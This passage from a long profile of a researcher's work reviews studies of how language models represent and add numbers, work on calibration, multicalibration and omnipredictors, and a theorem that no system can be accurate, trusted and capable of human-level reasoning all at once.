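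A plot of wave strength against frequency for the embeddings of pre-trained models has tall spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. In the 2024 study, the group took such spikes as a sign that models had learned something useful about numbers. In April 2026 the group published a test of that inference, written with Mikhail Belkin of the University of California, San Diego.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found the spikes in every language-trained model they examined. These included transformers as large as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and several models with other architectures. They also included GloVe and FastText, two older methods that only learn a list of numbers for each word. The spikes even appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, which would be enough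 to produce a pattern with period 10.

Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to test whether embeddings contain usable information about remainders. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal representation to test what can be read from it. The probe received the embedding of a number from 0 to 999 and had to give a remainder, such as the number's last digit, which is its remainder after division by 10. They scored the probes on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

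For a fair comparison, they trained several networks on the same 10 billion tokens of text. At period 10 the transformer scored 85, equivalent to getting the last digit right about 87 per cent of the time. An LSTM, an older kind of network also used in the regression study, had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer but scored no better than chance.

The reason is that a spike depends only on group averages. Sort the numbers into ten groups by last digit and average the embeddings in each group. Fu and colleagues proved that the total strength of the waves that repeat every 10 numbers is proportional to how far apart these ten averages are. If the strength is zero, all the averages coincide and the probe has nothing to work with. The spike is therefore necessary. (The theorem is stated for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. If three even numbers have the values −1,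 −1 and 2 and three odd ones 1, 1 and −2, both averages are zero, yet a cut at zero sorts four of the six correctly. The claim does hold for logistic regression, the method they used to fit their probes.)

The spike is not sufficient, because the averages can be far apart while the groups overlap. In one example, each number is placed on a line at 5 times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its remaining digits. When B is 0.03, all the numbers ending in 8 lie between 40 and 43, separate from the other groups, and a linear probe is almost perfect. When B is 31, 8 is still at 40 but 12 is at 41, and 18 is at 71 but 22 is at 72. The groups now overlap, and the best linear probe is right about 11 per cent of the time, although the period-10 waves are exactly as strong as when B is 0.03.

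Similarly, the LSTM's embeddings vary enormously in some directions for reasons unrelated to the last digit, and this variation obscures the periodic signal.

### What makes the remainder readable

Fu and colleagues then changed the training text in various ways while keeping the transformer the same. The spikes still appeared after every change, but some of the changes lowered the probe scores.

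| Change to the training text | Probe score at period 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers visible at once | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number visible at once | 45.0 |
| Context limited to 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of other documents | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | Chance |

The random draws kept each number as common as before, so frequency alone is enough to produce the spikes. Remainders become readable only if the training data also preserves which words go with which numbers, and it helps if numbers appear together.

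Architecture also mattered. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two recent designs that process text sequentially, scored almost as well as the transformer. The LSTM failed with both 4 and 12 layers. Adding residual connections, which let each layer's input bypass the layer, raised the LSTM's score at period 10 from chance to 39. The optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, had a smaller effect that varied by network. The transformer scored 85.4 with Muon and 72.1 with the more common AdamW, while Mamba-2 did slightly better with AdamW.

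For transformers trained only on addition, the results depended on the tokenizer, which decides how to split text into tokens. Their probe scores at periods 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect when they learned to add numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, but stayed near chance when every number and sum fitted into one token. With three-digit tokens, the model has to work with remainders. If the last tokens of two numbers are 700 and 600, for example, it must write 300 and carry 1, which is addition modulo 1,000. Single-token addition never wraps around like this. This difference would also explain the 2024 result that GPT-2-XL, trained from scratch on single-token sums, developed no high-frequency features.

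Fu and colleagues say that inferring learned modular structure from a spectrum alone is "unreliable". They name studies that made this inference, including the group's own 2024 paper and 2023 work by Neel Nanda and others.

This does not overturn the 2024 account of GPT-2-XL, because separate filtering experiments showed that accuracy collapses when particular frequencies are missing, which no spectrum could show. GPT-2-XL's embeddings also pass the new test, with scores of 99.8, 98.4 and 99.4 at periods 2, 5 and 10. The criticism applies to inferring a shared mechanism from similar-looking spectra in other models. The eight pre-trained models that Fu and colleagues probed did all score above 98 at these periods, but a probe shows only that the information is present. Researchers would need to intervene on a model to show that it uses that information.

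### Rotation, digits or a bag of heuristics

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, intervened in this way on GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, with numbers from 0 to 99. They describe each number's representation as a generalized helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In their account, the model adds by rotation, as on a clock face. For example, on the circle with period 10, 15 is at 180 degrees and 93 is at 108 degrees. The angles add up to 288 degrees, the position of 8.

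In their main test, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal state for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, close to the 8.34 from inserting the model's true state for the right number. A general-purpose summary with the same number of components raised it by 6.13. On some other tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than that summary, so it probably isn't the whole representation.

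The helix and the 2024 account both combine a rough size with several remainders, but the two accounts differ on which parts of the model perform the addition. In GPT-J, attention mostly carries the two numbers to the final position, where the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them. In GPT-2-XL, attention supplies most of the information about remainders. The models may add differently, particularly since only GPT-2-XL was fine-tuned on addition, or the two research methods may attribute the computation to different parts.

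In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva propose a simpler representation with a separate circle for each digit. Their probes recovered every number in the validation set from the best layer of Mistral 7B. Probes trained on numerals also worked on numbers written as words, with 68.6 per cent accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3 8B. For the last digit, this account matches a Fourier feature of period 10. It covers how a model stores numbers but not how it adds them.

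Independent work supports the periodic representation but complicates the 2024 account of gradual refinement. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues found that eight models from three families share the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. Pushing a model's internal state towards the wave pattern of the correct answer corrected up to 30 per cent of its multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of its division errors. Their sine-wave probes could also read the result of an addition more precisely in early layers than the 2024 readout had suggested. That readout was designed for the last layer, so it may have missed information that earlier layers hold in another form.

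The most sceptical account is the "bag of heuristics". In Kantamneni and Tegmark's summary, Nikankin and colleagues claim that language models do arithmetic with heuristics implemented by particular neurons and have no definite algorithm. One neuron might favour answers between 100 and 120, and another answers that end in 8. This description is similar to the 2024 study's account, in which the two signals for 15 + 93 are rules of this kind. The disagreement is over whether the rules amount to a general procedure. GPT-J got only 80.5 per cent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, so if it adds by rotation, it does so imprecisely.

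## When can a model be trusted? Calibration and a limit theorem

GPT-J got about a fifth of its sums wrong. These errors do less harm if a model also reliably estimates how likely each answer is to be right. Sharan has worked on such estimates since the MIT postdoc, at first for much simpler predictors than language models. In 2025, Sharan turned to systems that never give a wrong answer.

### Calibration within groups

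A model is calibrated if events that it predicts with probability p happen a fraction p of the time. When a calibrated weather model gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 30 per cent of those days. Calibration is a weak requirement. Where it rains on 30 per cent of days, a model that predicts 30 per cent every morning is perfectly calibrated but does not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

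Calibration can also hide errors about particular groups. Suppose a model estimates a 20 per cent risk of an illness for each of 400 patients, and 80 of them fall ill, as follows.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Men | 30 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Everyone | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80 of 400 |

The model is calibrated overall and within each sex and each age group. But older women actually have a 30 per cent risk, and a hospital that treats everyone above 25 per cent would wrongly leave them untreated. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. This model is multicalibrated if the collection contains only the two sexes and the two age groups, but not if it also contains older women.

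Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced the idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) as a protection against discrimination. They proved that for any collection of large groups there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. Their algorithm looks for a group in which some prediction is off, corrects it for that group, and repeats until it finds no more errors. In the example, it would raise the prediction for older women to about 30 per cent.

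### One predictor for many decisions

A loss function measures how bad each action is for each possible outcome. Engineers normally choose one before training. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) showed how to choose it after training. Sharan did most of his work on the paper at MIT, and it appeared in 2022 at ITCS, a theoretical computer science conference.

One of their motivating examples is a model that predicts whether a person has an infectious disease. Keeping a healthy person at home does some harm, and so does letting an infected person out. If the second harm is 4 times the first, people should stay at home once their risk exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. For a job in a nursing home, the ratio might be 99, which lowers the threshold to 1 per cent. Someone with a 5 per cent risk could go for a walk but not work in the nursing home.

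The true probabilities would work for both decisions, but in general nobody can learn them from data. A rule trained for one decision also may not work for another. In an example from the paper, the chance of a positive outcome is x₁/(x₁ + x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements. The best rule is to act when x₁ − x₂ is positive if the threshold is 50 per cent, and when 4x₁ − x₂ is positive if the threshold is 20 per cent. These two scores rank people differently, so no rescaling of one produces the other.

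An omnipredictor is a single predictor that can be used with every loss function in a family. For each loss, a simple conversion turns its predictions into actions whose average loss is almost as low as that of the best rule in some comparison class, even if the best rule differs from one loss to the next. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a predictor multicalibrated for the comparison class is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that meet mild technical conditions. The conversion essentially treats the predictions as true probabilities.

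To see why, take all the people whose predicted risk is 20 per cent. Multicalibration means that, among them, a rule's action has almost no correlation with the outcome, so its average action is nearly the same for those who fall ill and those who don't. When the loss is convex, the loss from an average action is never greater than the average loss from the separate actions. Replacing the rule's varied actions with their average therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, and the best single action for people at 20 per cent risk does at least as well as that average.

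The argument fails for non-convex losses, and Gopalan and colleagues showed that a multicalibrated predictor need not be an omnipredictor for such losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that covers them. The theorem requires only calibration and multiaccuracy (predictions that are right on average in each group), but multiaccuracy must hold for a richer collection of functions that depends on the losses. Both guarantees are relative to the comparison class, so an omnipredictor may be poor if every rule in the class is poor.

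### Multicalibration in practice

Ordinary training might already produce multicalibrated models, which would make a separate correction step unnecessary. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested this on five tabular, two text and two image datasets, each with 10 to 20 overlapping groups. They ran two families of multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times and compared models by their largest calibration error in any group.

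On tabular data, the extra step seldom helped models that were already well calibrated, such as simple neural networks and logistic regression. On a US health survey, a neural network's worst-group error was 0.086 without the step and 0.076 with the better algorithm, a difference within the noise. The main exception was a mortgage dataset, where the error fell by 0.03 to 0.07.

Poorly calibrated models gained more. On the health survey, the original 2017 algorithm cut the worst-group error of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, from 0.287 to 0.104. But isotonic regression, a standard recalibration method that ignores groups, reduced it to 0.122 with no tuning. The 2017 algorithm also ended with exactly the same error, and the same accuracy of 83.5 per cent, for all six kinds of model. The best setting probably gave all the training data to the multicalibration step, so that the algorithm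 replaced the models instead of correcting them. The neural network alone was more accurate, at 86.4 per cent.

The step was more useful for image and text models, where the 2017 algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments. For a vision transformer that classified tissue images, the error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. For a small language model that classified online comments, it fell from 0.060 to 0.043, but isotonic regression reached 0.032. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying the standard methods first. Their results cover only yes-or-no predictions and groups that make up more than 0.5 per cent of the data. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes part of the practical difficulty to the way the algorithms repeatedly round predictions to a finite set of values.

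### Confidence that people can use

Calibration scores do not show whether an uncertainty estimate helps the person who sees it. In the 2025 position paper *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, including Sharan, argue that research on language models has neglected this question. They reviewed 40 methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, all intended to help users make decisions, and 22 benchmarks for testing such methods.

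Seventeen of the benchmarks test question answering or common-sense reasoning, but only 6.3 per cent of queries in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, are factual questions. Just two benchmarks combine a real use, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard, and none involves a decision with serious consequences.

Devic and colleagues also object that the benchmarks test mainly epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the limits of the model. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the world. For example, a patient with flu and a patient with an allergy can have identical symptoms. Only one of the 22 benchmarks deliberately includes aleatoric uncertainty. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, argues that popular definitions of the two terms contradict each other and lose their meaning once a model can interact with its user.

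Devic and colleagues' most important criticism is of calibration as a goal. They cite an experiment with an older kind of model in which people did better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. One possible explanation is that people discount advice, so an overstated probability shifts their judgment by about the right amount. They therefore want trials that compare people who receive advice with a confidence estimate, advice alone, or no advice.

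The paper acknowledges the objection that user trials are slow and expensive, but argues that a bad deployment costs more. Its example is a sepsis warning tool from the software company Epic. The tool performed poorly in use, and the way it was implemented also made clinicians distrust it so much that they tried to keep it out of their decisions. This is a good argument for testing tools in real use, but the tool was not a language model, so the case provides little evidence about how a language model should present its uncertainty. The paper includes no user trial, and it is not known whether better calibration scores help people who use language models.

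Others have since proposed different standards. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou found that widely used confidence estimates can look well calibrated yet break the rules of probability. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, an AI system refines an expert's list of possible answers. The goal is to add answers the expert missed without removing correct ones.

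### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Sharan's most direct statement on AI safety is a theorem about systems that may abstain but must never be wrong. He and Rina Panigrahy of Google Research, with whom he had written an earlier paper on neural networks, first posted it in September as *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025). They retitled the paper *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* for publication at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. They now call "accurate" what they had called "safe", and "human-level reasoning" what they had called "artificial general intelligence". The new terms fit better, since a system that never makes a false claim could still be unsafe in other ways.

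The published version defines three properties of a system that either answers a problem or abstains.

- **Accuracy:** the system never gives a wrong answer.
- **Trust:** some set of people assume that the system is accurate.
- **Human-level reasoning:** whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The theorem states that no system can have all three. Its proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Take a system A that judges whether programs halt, and assume for simplicity that A always finishes and involves no randomness. Then write a program G that runs A on G's own code:

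```
if A answers "G halts": loop forever
otherwise: stop
```

If A answers that G halts, G loops forever and the answer is wrong. An accurate A therefore never gives that answer, so G takes the other branch and halts. Answering that G loops forever would also be wrong, so A must abstain. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and conclude that G halts. A can never solve this problem, so it is not a human-level reasoning system.

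The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or may run forever. In that version, the program receives a record of A's run as input and checks the record instead of running A.

### Planning, networks and calibration

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, where the task is to find a sequence of moves to a goal or prove that none exists. They treat each state of a running program as a position, each step as a move and halting as the goal. Their program halts only if A answers that it never halts. People who trust A can prove that the goal cannot be reached, but A must abstain.

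Graph reachability is the problem of deciding whether a path links two points in a network. A computer can always solve it by searching the whole of a finite network, so this version of the theorem concerns time. The program stops as soon as A answers that it will not halt within T steps, so A is wrong if it gives that answer early. On the corresponding network of size T, an accurate A must abstain unless it runs for nearly T steps. If T is a trillion, A needs about a trillion steps to answer, but the human proof is still a few lines long.

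A more general version covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever enters a state that someone has defined as harmful. Here A must always finish and must not enter such states itself.

Panigrahy and Sharan also replace accuracy with a form of calibration. If A answers "halts" with probability p, the program's actual chance of halting must be within 0.25 of p. Their program runs A on itself many times to estimate whether p is above or below one half, then does the opposite. If p is 0.4, the program halts with probability at least 0.99, and if p is 0.6, with probability at most 0.01. In both cases A is off by at least 0.59. A can stay calibrated only by never answering "halts", and then the program halts with probability at least 0.99. (The theorem states that A must always abstain, but the definition would still let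 it answer "does not halt" up to a quarter of the time. Either way, A never gives the right answer.)

This condition is much stricter than ordinary statistical calibration because it applies to each program separately. A system could be calibrated over a million programs and still be wrong about one of them, so the theorem places no such limit on ordinary calibration.

### How much the theorem shows

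The human proof that G halts assumes that A is accurate. Without that assumption, a person can prove only that if A is accurate, then G halts. An AI system could prove this too. But if A assumed its own accuracy and answered that G halts, G would loop and the assumption would be false. People can safely conclude that G halts only because their answers don't affect what G does.

The same gap can arise between two AI systems or two people. A second AI system that assumed A's accuracy could also prove that G halts. Someone could also write a program that loops forever if Alice types "halts" within an hour and otherwise stops. If Alice never makes a false claim, she can't give the right answer in that hour, but Bob, who trusts her, can. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that human reasoning is superior in general. They also point out that a better system that can handle G would still be limited,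 because the same construction yields a new program that the better system can't handle.

If A is accurate, G counts against it only once someone trusts A, because this proof that G halts assumes that A is accurate. One person's trust is enough, even though it does not change A itself. The 2025 version described trust as scientific acceptance that a system is safe. The published version ties trust to a particular set of people, which makes this dependence on trust easier to see.

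The definitions are also demanding. A system counts as inaccurate if it gives one wrong answer in a billion, and as lacking human-level reasoning if it fails on a single contrived program. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that a system could still solve "a vast number of interesting instances" and that looser definitions might allow all three properties. They defend the strict definitions by arguing that even small error rates may be intolerable in critical tasks, and that Gödel's and Turing's worst-case results also identified real limits. More speculatively, they suggest that general-purpose systems may encounter problems that refer to the system itself.

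Panigrahy and Sharan also distinguish their theorem from an argument by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose. Lucas and Penrose held that people can see the truth of statements that a given formal system cannot prove, and that human minds therefore surpass any machine. A standard objection is that people can't be sure their own reasoning is consistent. Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this objection by limiting their claim to accurate and trusted systems and by stating the assumption of accuracy openly. Their paper appears to have received no published reply so far.

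The theorem does not predict what AI systems can do in practice. Since its first version appeared, AI systems have proved major open problems in mathematics, which the theorem does not rule out. People can use such a proof without trusting the system that found it, because mathematicians or a separate proof checker can verify each step.

Sharan's publication list of October 2025 includes several papers on fairness but, apart from this one, none on AI governance or catastrophic risk. Sharan does not appear to have made any other public statement on either subject. The 2023 remark about how little researchers understand machine learning concerned its scientific foundations.
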